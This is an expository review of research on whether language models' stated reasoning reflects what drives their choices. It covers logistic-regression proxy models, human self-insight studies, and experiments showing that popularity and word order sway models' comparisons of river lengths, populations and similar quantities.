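# Whether Language Models' Stated Reasoning Reflects the Heuristics Behind Their Choices

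## Choices, stated reasons and rules fitted from outside

People now ask large language models to make choices, such as which of two treatments looks better, which candidate to interview, or which piece of software to install. The reply usually includes a reason that reads well, but that reason may not describe what produced the choice. To study this, researchers often set the stated reasons aside at first, collect many of the model's choices, and work out from the choices alone what they depend on.

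Suppose someone asks a model whether the Danube or the Ural is longer. The model picks the Danube and explains that it runs for about 2,850 kilometres, against roughly 2,430 for the Ural. The answer and the figures are right. The same person then asks about a thousand more pairs of rivers, many of them obscure. The model mostly picks the more famous river and leans towards whichever is named first, even when the lengths it gives in reply to a direct question imply the opposite answer. The figures may therefore have had little to do with its choice of the Danube, since fame and word order would have produced the same answer. This example is invented, but *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that fame and word order swayed real models in similar comparisons.

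The choice in that story is the option the model picks. Its *stated reasoning* is anything it writes, before or after choosing, to explain the choice. Fame and word order are *surface cues*, features of the question that can sway the choice without bearing on the correct answer. A *heuristic* is a simple rule that picks an answer from one or a few cues, such as "the more famous one is bigger". *Internal consistency* is how often the model's choices agree with the facts it gives when asked for them directly.

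From a thousand choices, the researcher can also build a *proxy model*, a simple statistical model, usually a logistic regression, fitted to predict those choices. It uses no information about the language model except its choices. So when the proxy model and the stated reasoning disagree, either could be wrong, and much of what follows depends on telling which.

### Convincing reasons and faithful ones

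One form of stated reasoning is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Another is the *self-explanation*, a reason the model gives for its own choice, either in the answer or when asked. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) use the second term to mark a change in the field. A separate program usually produced the explanation before, whereas now the system that makes the prediction also explains it.

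A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. A chain of thought can therefore shape the answer that follows, even if it is a poor account of what shaped that answer. A self-explanation written after the choice can only report on it.

Either kind of text can convince a reader without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the two qualities need separate names. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, and *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what produced the choice. They worry about a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no explanation,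 or at least more confidently wrong. Madsen and colleagues have the same worry about self-explanations, which are often very convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject testing faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation seems right or whether it helps them. People who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. To show that an unfaithful explanation can still help, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

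They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails, and a verdict of "not faithful" on those grounds is not very informative. But researchers measure the degree of faithfulness in several ways. One study may compare the attribute a model names with the attribute a proxy model picks out. Another may plant a hint in the question and report the *verbalization rate*, the share of responses in which the reasoning cites a given factor as a ground for the decision. A third may use a *probe*, a simple classifier that extracts a piece of information from the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer). A model could score well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without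 knowing which test produced it.

### How logistic regression turns choices into weights

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from one or more numbers. In the river case, the outcome is whether the model picks the first-named river. Suppose the only cue is fame, coded as +1 when the first river is more famous and −1 when the second is. The researcher has 200 choices. In 100 of them the first river was more famous, and the model picked it 80 times. In the other 100 the second river was more famous, and the model picked the first river 50 times.

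The method works with odds. Eighty picks against twenty is odds of 4 to 1, and fifty against fifty is 1 to 1. One starting value and one multiplier account for both figures: start with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the first-named river, double them when that river is the more famous, and halve them when it is not. Taking logarithms turns the multiplying into adding, which gives the usual formula:

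log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x

Here p is the probability that the model picks the first river, x is the fame cue, and b₀ and b₁ are the numbers to find. In this example both equal the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The constant b₀ measures the effect of word order, which is the model's lean towards the first-named river regardless of fame. The coefficient b₁ is the weight on fame, and it would be zero if fame made no difference.

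Two numbers can match two percentages exactly. With more cues and messier data, no exact match exists, so the computer searches for the weights that would have made the observed choices most probable. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, give a version for choices between two options with several graded attributes. They code each attribute as −1, 0 or 1 for low, medium or high, subtract option B's level from option A's, multiply each difference by an *attribute weight*, and add the products to b₀. Each product is that attribute's contribution to the particular choice, and the *driver* is the attribute that contributes most according to the proxy model.

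The attribute with the largest weight is not always the driver of a particular choice. Suppose a proxy model for choices between drugs has weights of 1.2 on efficacy, 0.8 on safety and 0.3 on durability, with b₀ at zero. Drug A is one step better than drug B on efficacy, two steps worse on safety, and equal on durability. The contributions are +1.2, −1.6 and 0, which sum to −0.4. The proxy model therefore predicts drug B, at odds of about three to two, and the driver is safety, even though efficacy has the largest weight. A language model that gave safety as its reason would agree with the proxy model. If it gave efficacy instead, and the proxy model is right, it would be naming the attribute it usually weights most rather than the one that decided this choice.

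Researchers test a proxy model on *held-out choices*, which they did not use to fit it. A regression with enough weights can fit chance patterns in its data, so only new cases show whether it has captured a real regularity. Freedman and Toni, for instance, fitted their proxy on 400 decision problems and tested it on another 100, then compared the attributes that drove its predictions with those the language models named.

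### What psychologists learned from human judges

In 1923 Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, suggested in an agricultural article that linear models could show what was on a corn judge's mind. A linear model is the weighted sum described above, except that it predicts a rating rather than a choice. Dawes (1979) recounts Wallace's suggestion in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* and credits Hammond (1955) and Hoffman (1960) with pointing out in the psychological literature how accurately such models predict experts' judgments. Hoffman called the models *paramorphic* representations, meaning that they simulate the judge, who may never have computed a weighted sum.

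In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks on 11 factors from standard financial reports. Both showed substantial configural processing, in which the meaning of one factor depends on the others. A simple weighted sum of the factors cannot represent this dependence.

Psychologists use the term self-insight for the agreement between the weights an analyst fits to people's judgments and the weights those people report. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) summarises a line of work that includes Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review and Reilly and Doherty's *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992) as showing that people have partial insight into their weights, and that how much they seem to have depends on how the researcher measures it. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment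 Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They recognised the policy they had stated themselves no better than the one the researchers had derived from their prescriptions, which is odd if the stated policy came from introspection.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) took a harsher view of self-report in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In their best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no. In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to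 name a detergent. They said they chose it because the brand was famous or because their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using a theory of what would plausibly cause them. When the plausible cause is also the real one, the explanation is correct by luck rather than through introspection. The Danube example is closely parallel, because length is what should decide a question about river length, so a reason that cites it would sound right whether or not length affected the answer.

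Their evidence has limits, some of which they state. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. A later critique, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), found their review of earlier research selective and argued that demand characteristics, the hints in an experiment about which answers the experimenter expects, could account for their data. Shelf position is also a hard test, because nobody would think to mention it. People may be more aware of the features they were deliberately comparing.

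People can do much better on those features. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine attributes such as size and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted several models of choice to each person's decisions and correlated that person's fitted and reported weights. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study and 0.86 in a second that gave each participant a different set of homes. It fell to 0.57 when the options were real films and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

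These figures are much higher than most decision scientists surveyed had expected. Of the 147 who predicted the result for homes, only three guessed as high as 0.80, and the average guess was 0.44. Part of the accuracy arose because about half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, unlike people making everyday choices.

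Morris and colleagues then ran their most direct test of Nisbett and Wilson's account. They showed each participant's choices to an outside observer and paid the observer for working out the weights correctly. If people merely infer their own weights from their behaviour, or from common sense about homes, an observer should do just as well. Observers did worse, by 0.17 on the correlation for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants therefore knew something about their weights that observers did not, most likely through introspection, though the experiment cannot rule out other kinds of private belief.

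The 0.80 figure is not a suitable pass mark for language models, because it comes from correlating nine weights with nine reports, and a study that asks a model for its single most important attribute measures something else. The human work is more useful for interpreting a mismatch between stated and inferred policies. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a test of self-insight compares two reconstructions of the judgment process, one that the statistician infers from the judgments and one that the judge describes. Chen and colleagues add that a mismatch may not reflect a lack of insight, since the judge may be inconsistent or the analyst may have measured something other than what the judge had in mind.

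Their data show that the apparent accuracy of people's stated priorities can depend heavily on how attributes are measured. They used a public dataset in which 1,396 people said what they valued in answers from AI systems and then rated 29,347 answers. People who put a high priority on an attribute did not favour answers that scored higher on a text-based measure of it, so their statements looked uninformative. But the same people did favour answers from models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute, and by that measure their statements looked reasonably accurate.

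### What a good fit leaves open

A proxy model that predicts nearly every held-out choice may still describe a process that never took place. Imagine a chooser who compares two drugs on efficacy first. If they differ, it picks the better one and stops. If they tie, it moves on to safety, and after that to durability. Let each difference be −1, 0 or 1, with positive numbers favouring drug A. Now give a weighted sum the weights 4, 2 and 1. These are the cases in which the sum comes closest to going wrong:

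| Efficacy | Safety | Durability | Chooser picks | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −1 | A | 4 − 2 − 1 = +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | B | −4 + 2 + 1 = −1 |
| 0 | +1 | −1 | A | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| 0 | −1 | +1 | B | −2 + 1 = −1 |

The sum always has the right sign because efficacy counts for 4 and the other two together for at most 3, while safety counts for 2 and durability for at most 1. The sum therefore matches every choice, even though the chooser never weighs anything. In the first row, the sum makes the choice look close, with two drawbacks nearly outweighing one advantage, but the chooser stopped before it reached the drawbacks.

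The weights needed depend on the range of the differences. If a difference can run from −2 to 2, as in Freedman and Toni's problems, weights of 4, 2 and 1 can give the wrong choice. A drug that is one step better on efficacy, two steps worse on safety and one step worse on durability scores 4 − 4 − 1 = −1, although the rule would choose it. Weights of 9, 3 and 1 reproduce the rule's choices across this range. So when one set of weights fails to fit, another set still might.

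Much work on explanation assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without endorsing it, and the drug chooser is a counterexample. It also shows how a truthful report can fail a test. "I looked at efficacy and ignored the rest" is an exact account of the first row, but a researcher who took the weights 4, 2 and 1 literally would mark it down for leaving out safety. Research on people seems to have had a similar problem. According to Morris and colleagues, studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighed all the attributes, and so probably misjudged how much people knew about their choices. In their own data, only 40 percent of participants chose that way, and the rest used shortcuts.

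Repeating the same question can sometimes distinguish the two processes. A logistic regression with weights 4, 2 and 1 gives drug A a 73 percent chance of being chosen in the first row of the table, and a 99.9 percent chance when all three attributes favour it. A chooser that weighs the attributes with some randomness should therefore sometimes pick drug B in the first case and hardly ever in the second, while one that stops at efficacy should be equally consistent in both.

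Correlated cues cause a different problem, because one can stand in for another. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, as Lehmann and colleagues remark, so a model that always picks the more famous mountain will look as if it knows elevations. Suppose fame and height agree in 90 of 100 pairs, and the model goes by fame alone. A proxy model that contains only height will still predict 90 percent of the model's choices. Adding fame to the proxy model helps, but only the ten pairs in which the cues disagree can show which one the model follows. If the cues always agree, its choices cannot show this at all. Dawes describes a dispute that came close to this, over which bullet the Denver police should use. Ballistics experts rated the candidates on the risk of serious injury and on the danger to bystanders, and the two ratings were almost perfectly confounded, so no record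 of which bullets someone preferred could have shown which risk that person cared about.

The remedy is to design the questions so that the cues vary independently, which is much easier with a language model than with a police force. Lehmann and colleagues selected their pairs to remove correlations between cues, though they note that this works only for the cues they measured. The effect of an unmeasured cue can still be wrongly attributed to a measured cue that correlates with it.

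Even with independent cues, accurate prediction is weak evidence for a particular set of weights. Dawes reports a study in which 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions correlated 0.33 with the actual grades. Linear models fitted to the same judges reached 0.50, and similar results had led psychologists, including Dawes, to think that such a model captures a judge's policy and removes the inconsistency. Dawes and Corrigan then tried random weights, keeping only the direction of each measure, and these reached 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60, slightly better than weights fitted to actual grades and tested on new cases (0.57). The weights fitted to the judges therefore added nothing to accuracy beyond the direction of each measure.

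Dawes explains this by a "flat maximum", meaning that near the best weights, large changes in the weights make little difference to the output. Suppose two independent attributes, X and Y, have the same spread. The score X + 2Y puts more weight on Y and 2X + Y puts more weight on X, but the two scores correlate at 0.80. If the differences between options follow a normal distribution, a proxy model that used one score would predict about 80 percent of the decisions of a chooser who used the other, while misidentifying which attribute mattered more to that chooser.

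The correlations in that experiment are with an outcome, the students' grades, whereas a proxy model for a language model is built to predict the choices themselves. The flat maximum applies to both, but data are much easier to collect from a language model. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights on new cases. It is hard to get enough observations from busy doctors, but a language model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. With that many choices, a researcher can estimate the weights closely, but only the pairs on which rival weightings disagree provide evidence for one over another. The weightings X + 2Y and 2X + Y disagree on about one pair in five.

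## Surface cues and known facts in comparison questions

Questions that compare two things by a single number are a good test of whether a language model uses what it knows. "Which river is longer?" has one right answer, the sensible way to find it is obvious (recall the two lengths and pick the larger), and a researcher can ask for the two lengths separately. Lehmann and colleagues put such questions to ten models. The questions covered ten attributes: atomic numbers of elements, heights of buildings and of mountains, populations of cities and of countries, lengths of rivers, capacities of stadiums, enrolments of universities, heat of chilli peppers, and social-media followings of people. The values came from Wikidata, a public database, with up to 1,000 entities per attribute, though only 196 countries, 118 elements and 45 peppers.

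The researchers paired each entity with two others, one drawn at random from the lower half of the ranking and one from the upper half, which gave a mix of near-ties and easy cases. They tested each pair with 12 prompts, using three wordings that asked for the larger entity and three that asked for the smaller, each with the entities in both orders. The models came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so none is close to the leading systems of 2026. In the main experiments, the models answered without a chain of thought.

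### Right figures, wrong choices

In separate prompts, the researchers asked each model for the figures themselves, using three wordings per attribute and keeping the answer in which the model was most confident. This gave them three scores. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of choices that are correct. *Numerical accuracy* is the share of pairs that the model's own figures put in the right order, even if the figures are off. *Internal consistency* here is how often the model's choices match the order given by its own figures.

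Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy. Both scores cover the same pairs, so a model that simply compared its own figures would have scored the same on both. If a model had 80 percent numerical accuracy, 65 percent pairwise accuracy and 70 percent internal consistency, its choices and figures would disagree on 30 percent of the questions. The 15-point gap between the two accuracies means that only the choice would be right on 7.5 percent of the questions. On the other 22.5 percent, the model would have chosen wrongly although its own figures gave the right answer.

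Pairwise accuracy was barely above chance in the smallest models and rose with model size. Numerical accuracy rose less steadily. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate figures than some much larger models but chose the correct answer less often, so poor knowledge cannot explain their lower pairwise accuracy.

The method slightly inflates numerical accuracy. When a reply contained several numbers, Lehmann and colleagues' parsing program kept the one closest to the truth. This was meant to discard stray years and units, but it tends to raise accuracy. Picking the most confident of three numerical answers probably raises it too, since every choice was counted separately. They also dropped questions without a usable answer. For Llama3-8B, that removed 11 percent on average and nearly half for one attribute, almost always because the figure was missing. If the model failed to give figures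 mainly where its knowledge was poor, the filter partly explains its high score. Mistral-7B failed to give a figure less than 1 percent of the time, so the finding does not depend on Llama.

### Fame, order and association

Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues that might explain the choice when the figures did not. They measured *popularity* by page views. *Order* is which entity the prompt names first. *Co-occurrence* is how often a name appears near words like "longest" or "tallest". They estimated it from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. For each attribute, they averaged the embeddings of five adjectives for high values and five for low values, then subtracted the low average from the high one to get a direction from small to large. An entity scores high if its embedding points in that direction. The score can be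 misleading. For example, it ranks Palermo above Islamabad, which has nearly three times as many people.

Popularity is often a good guide. The more popular country has the larger population in 68 percent of the pairs, and the more popular stadium has more seats in 65 percent. Elements are the exception because the famous ones, such as hydrogen and carbon, are light. The more popular element has the higher atomic number only 24 percent of the time.

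To separate the cues from knowledge and from one another, the researchers described every question by four yes-or-no facts:

- whether the larger entity is the more popular one
- whether the prompt names it first
- whether it has the higher co-occurrence score
- whether the model's own figures put the pair in the right order

Four such facts make 16 combinations, or cells. For each wording, the researchers counted the questions in the smallest cell and drew the same number at random from every other cell. In the resulting subset, each fact holds for exactly half the questions, regardless of the other three, so a model can no longer appear knowledgeable by choosing the more famous option. This discarded a lot of data, leaving, for example, 1,440 of 15,051 questions about mountains for Mistral-24B and only 84 of 19,152 about social-media followings for OLMo2-1B.

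They measured each cue's effect with a *risk ratio*, which is the model's accuracy when the cue points to the right answer divided by its accuracy when the cue points to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means no effect. Order had the highest ratio of the three cues in every model and reached almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. A model with a ratio of 2 and an overall accuracy of 50 percent is correct 67 percent of the time when the right answer is in the favoured position and 33 percent when it is not, so it picks that position two times out of three. Popularity had ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25 and co-occurrence about 1.05 to 1.15. At an overall accuracy of 60 percent, a ratio of 1.2 means 65 percent accuracy when the cue points to the right answer and 55 percent when it points to the wrong one.

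The same ratio, calculated for the model's own figures, was around 1.5 in the largest models. In most small and mid-sized models it was lower than the ratio for order, meaning their answers depended less on which river was longer by their own figures than on which one the prompt named first.

Ratios are hard to compare across models because they depend on where each model starts. A gain of 10 points is a ratio of 1.25 for a model that starts at 40 percent and 1.125 for one that starts at 80 percent. Lehmann and colleagues warn against such comparisons in an appendix, but they make one when they write that reliance on the figures grows with model size. Ranking order and figures within each model gives better evidence for that claim.

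The evidence for a causal effect is also strongest for order. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a hidden property of the entities is very unlikely to explain the effect. The evidence is weaker for popularity and co-occurrence. The researchers estimate that an unmeasured factor could explain either effect with only a fairly weak link to both the cue and accuracy, a risk ratio of about 1.1 to 1.6.

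### Predicting the choice from the cues alone

Lehmann and colleagues next built a proxy model, a regression they call a meta-predictor, to predict whether the language model will pick the first-named entity. The regression's constant captures word order. Its two inputs record only which entity is more popular and which has the higher co-occurrence score, so it can make at most four different predictions. The researchers fitted it separately for each language model, wording and attribute and tested it on held-out choices.

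Averaged over the ten attributes, the cue-based predictor correctly predicted 59 and 60 percent of the choices of the two 1B models, 66 to 70 percent for the models from 1.7B to 8B, and 64 or 65 percent for the three largest. The researchers compared it with a predictor that always follows the model's own figures, whose accuracy is the same as the model's internal consistency. The cues were more accurate for the smallest models, and the figures were more accurate for the larger ones.

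Lehmann and colleagues conclude that in small models "heuristics largely override principled reasoning". This seems too strong for the 1B models. Surface cues predict their choices correctly 59 percent of the time, when guessing would get 50, so most of their behaviour remains unexplained. The cues come out ahead only because the models' figures predict the choices even less well. The reversal with size comes mostly from the figures getting better at predicting the choice, since the cues' accuracy hardly changes between 8B and 32B.

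A score of 65 percent also does not show that a 32B model follows cues. The researchers appear to have fitted the regression to the full set of pairs, where popularity and truth are correlated, so a model that ignored popularity and was always right would still seem to partly follow it. The table compares how often the better of the two cues agrees with the truth and how well the regression predicted the choices of two of the models. For elements, the rule is reversed, so the less popular one counts as larger.

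| Attribute | Best single cue agrees with the truth | Regression predicts OLMo2-7B | Regression predicts Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic number | 76% | 72% | 75% |
| Country population | 68% | 81% | 70% |
| City population | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| River length | 61% | 67% | 65% |
| Social-media following | 58% | 80% | 60% |
| Building height | 55% | 71% | 64% |
| Average of all ten | 62% | 70% | 65% |

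A model that always answered correctly would score about 62 percent in the last two columns, and Qwen3-32B scores 65. So the cues could predict Qwen3-32B's choices mostly because its answers are correct. But cues predict 80 percent of OLMo2-7B's choices about social-media followings, where they agree with the truth only 58 percent of the time, and a model that relied on the facts could not produce that gap.

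### Four outcomes and a coin

The researchers also sorted each choice by whether it matched the prediction from the figures, the prediction from the cues, both or neither. Few matched neither, which they take to mean that numerical reasoning, surface cues or both can explain most choices.

Much of that result is arithmetic. There are only two options, so a choice can match neither prediction only when the predictions agree and the model picks the other option. Suppose a model chooses by coin flip, and the two predictors are unrelated to it and to each other. The predictors agree on half the pairs, and the model picks the other option on half of those. A quarter of the choices therefore match neither prediction, and the other 75 percent count as explained even though the model chose at random. If the predictors agreed on 60 percent of pairs, 70 percent of the choices would still count as explained.

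Random guessing would also produce another reported pattern, in which choices that matched only the figures were mostly correct and choices that matched only the cues were mostly wrong. The pattern would arise because the figures are usually right, and a choice that matches only the cues contradicts them. If the figures are right on three-quarters of the pairs where they and the cues disagree, random guesses will be right 75 percent of the time when they match the figures and 25 percent of the time when they match the cues.

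Random guessing, however, would split the disputed pairs evenly between the cues and the figures. The 1B models sided with the cues more often than with the figures, and the larger models did the reverse, so guessing does not explain this difference. It also does not explain why few of the larger models' choices matched neither, since guessing would leave a quarter or more matching neither.

A follow-up experiment provides better evidence. The researchers took the questions on which figures, cues and choice had all agreed, swapped only the order of the two names, and asked again. In larger models such as OLMo2-32B and Mistral-24B, roughly half of these questions stayed in the same category and about 30 percent moved to "figures only". Both categories mean that the model kept its answer, so these models did so about 80 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Smaller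 and mid-sized models, especially OLMo2-7B, often switched to the other entity, as the order cue predicted. Their first answers to those questions had looked like knowledge but depended at least partly on word order.

### When larger models fall back on cues

Lehmann and colleagues compared questions on which a model's choice matched only its figures ("figures only") with those on which it matched only the cues ("cues only"). They used Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For the gap between the model's two figures, d rose from about 0.04 in the 1B models to about 0.79 at 32B. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a random "figures only" question has a wider gap than a random "cues only" question 51 percent of the time at 1B and 71 percent at 32B. The large models also followed the cues more when their figures were inaccurate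 or varied between wordings. Inaccuracy and variation made much less difference in small models.

Relying on popularity may well be sensible when a model recalls similar lengths for two rivers. If its river lengths are typically off by a fifth, it can barely tell which river is longer from figures of 1,000 and 1,050 kilometres, but it can easily tell from 1,000 and 3,000. The more popular river is the longer one in 61 percent of pairs, so popularity can be the better guide in the first case, although it is presumably also less reliable when the rivers are nearly the same length.

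Lehmann and colleagues also describe larger models as choosing strategically between two methods, a possible sign of "meta-cognitive capability". But the data could come from a model that uses one method throughout. Suppose a model always gives 1 point to the more famous river and 2 points to the longer one for every doubling in length. A river twice as long then beats a more famous one by 2 points to 1, but a river 20 percent longer earns only about half a point and loses. The model would appear to switch from facts to fame as the gap in length narrowed, even though it did the same sum every time. The researchers say that this part of their analysis is descriptive and does not identify causes.

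### Whether the figures were available during the choice

All of these comparisons rely on the assumption that the model could have used a figure from one prompt when answering another. The study's own examples give some reason to doubt this. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave the length of the river Breg as 120 kilometres and the Krka as 76. When it reasoned about which was shorter, it wrote that the Breg was perhaps 30 kilometres long and the Krka around 70, and it chose the Breg. That choice was correct, since the true lengths are 49 and 73 kilometres, and it followed from the figures in the reasoning. The study would still count it as inconsistent because the Krka is shorter according to the direct answers.

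Other work suggests that this is common. Wolfram and Schein tested gpt-4o in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* and found that it made the same mistakes across different phrasings and languages. However, prompts of a substantially different kind often gave inconsistent results, even when they relied on the same information. "How long is the Breg?" and "Which is shorter, the Breg or the Krka?" arguably differ in this way.

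A model may not even have one stable ranking for its choices to match. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models repeatedly compare the populations of 50 American cities and the half-lives of 50 isotopes, in both orders and four wordings. A single ranking plus random noise could not explain the choices, even with wording and order held fixed. A mixture of several rankings usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. In two of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver came third, almost level with New York, but in the most common one it came 41st. Nobody has checked these rankings against anything inside the model, so they may be no more than a convenient description. If they are roughly right, though, there is no clear answer to whether a choice about Denver agrees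 with "the" population in the model.

That experiment is also the closest to a repeat of the comparison test on newer models, though it did not measure fame or co-occurrence. The mixture analysis found essentially one ranking of the cities in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, both from 2026, and between two and five in most of the other models. A single ranking can still be wrong. OLMo 3 7B had only one ranking for half-lives, which Chawla and colleagues suspect reflects ignorance.

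There is good evidence, allowing for the generous parsing, that users get more right answers by asking these models for both figures and comparing them than by asking for the choice directly. But answers alone cannot show whether the model had the figures available while it was choosing but chose based on fame or word order instead. Testing that requires measurements of the model's activations.

### What thinking changes

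Lehmann and colleagues repeated the experiment with the three Qwen3 models, letting them write a chain of thought of up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) before answering. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency rose by almost the same amount. Consistency was still well below the 100 percent expected if the models were recalling two figures and comparing them.

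To find out why, the researchers read a sample of the reasoning texts. In many of them, the model seemed to settle on an answer before it produced any figures and then cite figures that supported it. In others, the figures differed from those it gave when asked directly. Some texts contained no reasoning, and some ran out of space. The researchers conclude that the texts often reflect rationalisation rather than calculation. They base this on manual inspection, did not count how often each pattern occurred, and leave a systematic analysis to later work.

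The order of the sentences is also weak evidence of how the model chose its answer. In the Breg example, the claim that the Krka is "a bit longer" comes before any lengths. The model could have chosen an answer first and then generated reasons for it, or it could have correctly recalled which river is longer.

Reasoning also raised accuracy, which could not have happened if the text only justified answers the model would have given anyway. When the researchers repeated the 16-cell analysis with thinking switched on, the effects of popularity, order and co-occurrence became negligible in the 8B and 32B models, though order still had a large effect in the 1.7B model. Reasoning seems to have made the two larger models rely on figures, but not always the ones they gave when asked directly. This would explain why the effects of the cues faded while consistency stayed imperfect.

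### Whether longer reasoning reduces other biases

Experiments on other kinds of choice have been less encouraging. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models 30 management scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in something irrelevant, such as a stray number or a description in terms of losses instead of gains. The study measured bias as the shift in the average answer between versions, as a fraction of the answer scale. In four model families, the reasoning models shifted slightly more than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 0.031 (95 percent interval −0.010 to 0.074). The typical shift was 0.24 to 0.30, so a large benefit from reasoning is unlikely on these questions. Within each model, bias did not reliably fall as the reasoning got longer.

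The amount of reasoning in that study was modest, however, with GPT-5.1 averaging fewer than 120 tokens whatever limit Kraishan set. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the question before answering reduced the influence of a stray number in all five relevant scenarios, but with so few scenarios that could be chance (p = 0.057).

Reasoning can strengthen the effect of order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured position bias in four models of 8 or 9 billion parameters with and without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, the estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2, and it changed direction in Qwen 3, from 0.31 to −1.14. Choices also generally became more deterministic, so part of the increase may reflect a stronger effect of every factor that influenced the models, not only order. By contrast, *On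 the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the performance of reasoning models depended less than that of other models on where the relevant material appeared among several documents. This is a different kind of position effect, though, because the task is to find an answer rather than to choose between two options.

These results may be compatible. Questions about river lengths or documents have a fact that reasoning can find, which leaves word order with less influence, whereas a choice between two gambles or two management plans has no such fact. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that fits this explanation. Language models played a game with four buttons, one of which lit up red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. After up to 15 tries, they had to name the odd one out.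 The researchers used a statistical model of the choices to separate the use of evidence from fixed preferences for certain buttons. In the eight language models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning cut the losses from misreading the evidence by 10.9 percentage points. The fixed preferences shrank in only some models and varied even among the best performers.

### Wording that predicts confidence

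A chain of thought can also supply surface cues. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning texts from seven models on multiple-choice questions. They defined confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option, and used a regression to find which words and short phrases in the reasoning predicted it. Phrases such as "options hmm" and "answer wait let" predicted higher confidence, although a human reader would read them as doubt, while "really stuck" and "let check" predicted lower confidence.

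Some of these phrases probably reflect the question more than the reasoning. "Denote" and "equation let number" also predicted low confidence, and they are typical of mathematics problems, which made up one of the five question sets. To test for a causal effect, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.33 to 0.21 in Qwen 2.5 and from 0.29 to 0.13 in Phi-4 mini. But telling the models to use the same phrases also shrank it, to 0.25 and 0.13. If the phrases caused overconfidence, the two instructions should have had opposite effects. Changing the prompt altered the models' confidence, but this does not establish that the phrases were responsible.

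### Cue fits to newer models and to models that grade

Researchers have measured how surface cues relate to the choices of more recent commercial models, mostly on questions without a right answer. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, which of two numbers, baby names or invented cities they preferred. Each model made 20,000 comparisons per type of item, across 50 wordings and both orders. The models chose the larger number 70 to 79 percent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the baby name listed first in 82 percent of comparisons, while the other four models did so in 51 to 57 percent. Strong order effects can therefore occur in commercial models as well as small open ones, but their size varies greatly between models and tasks.

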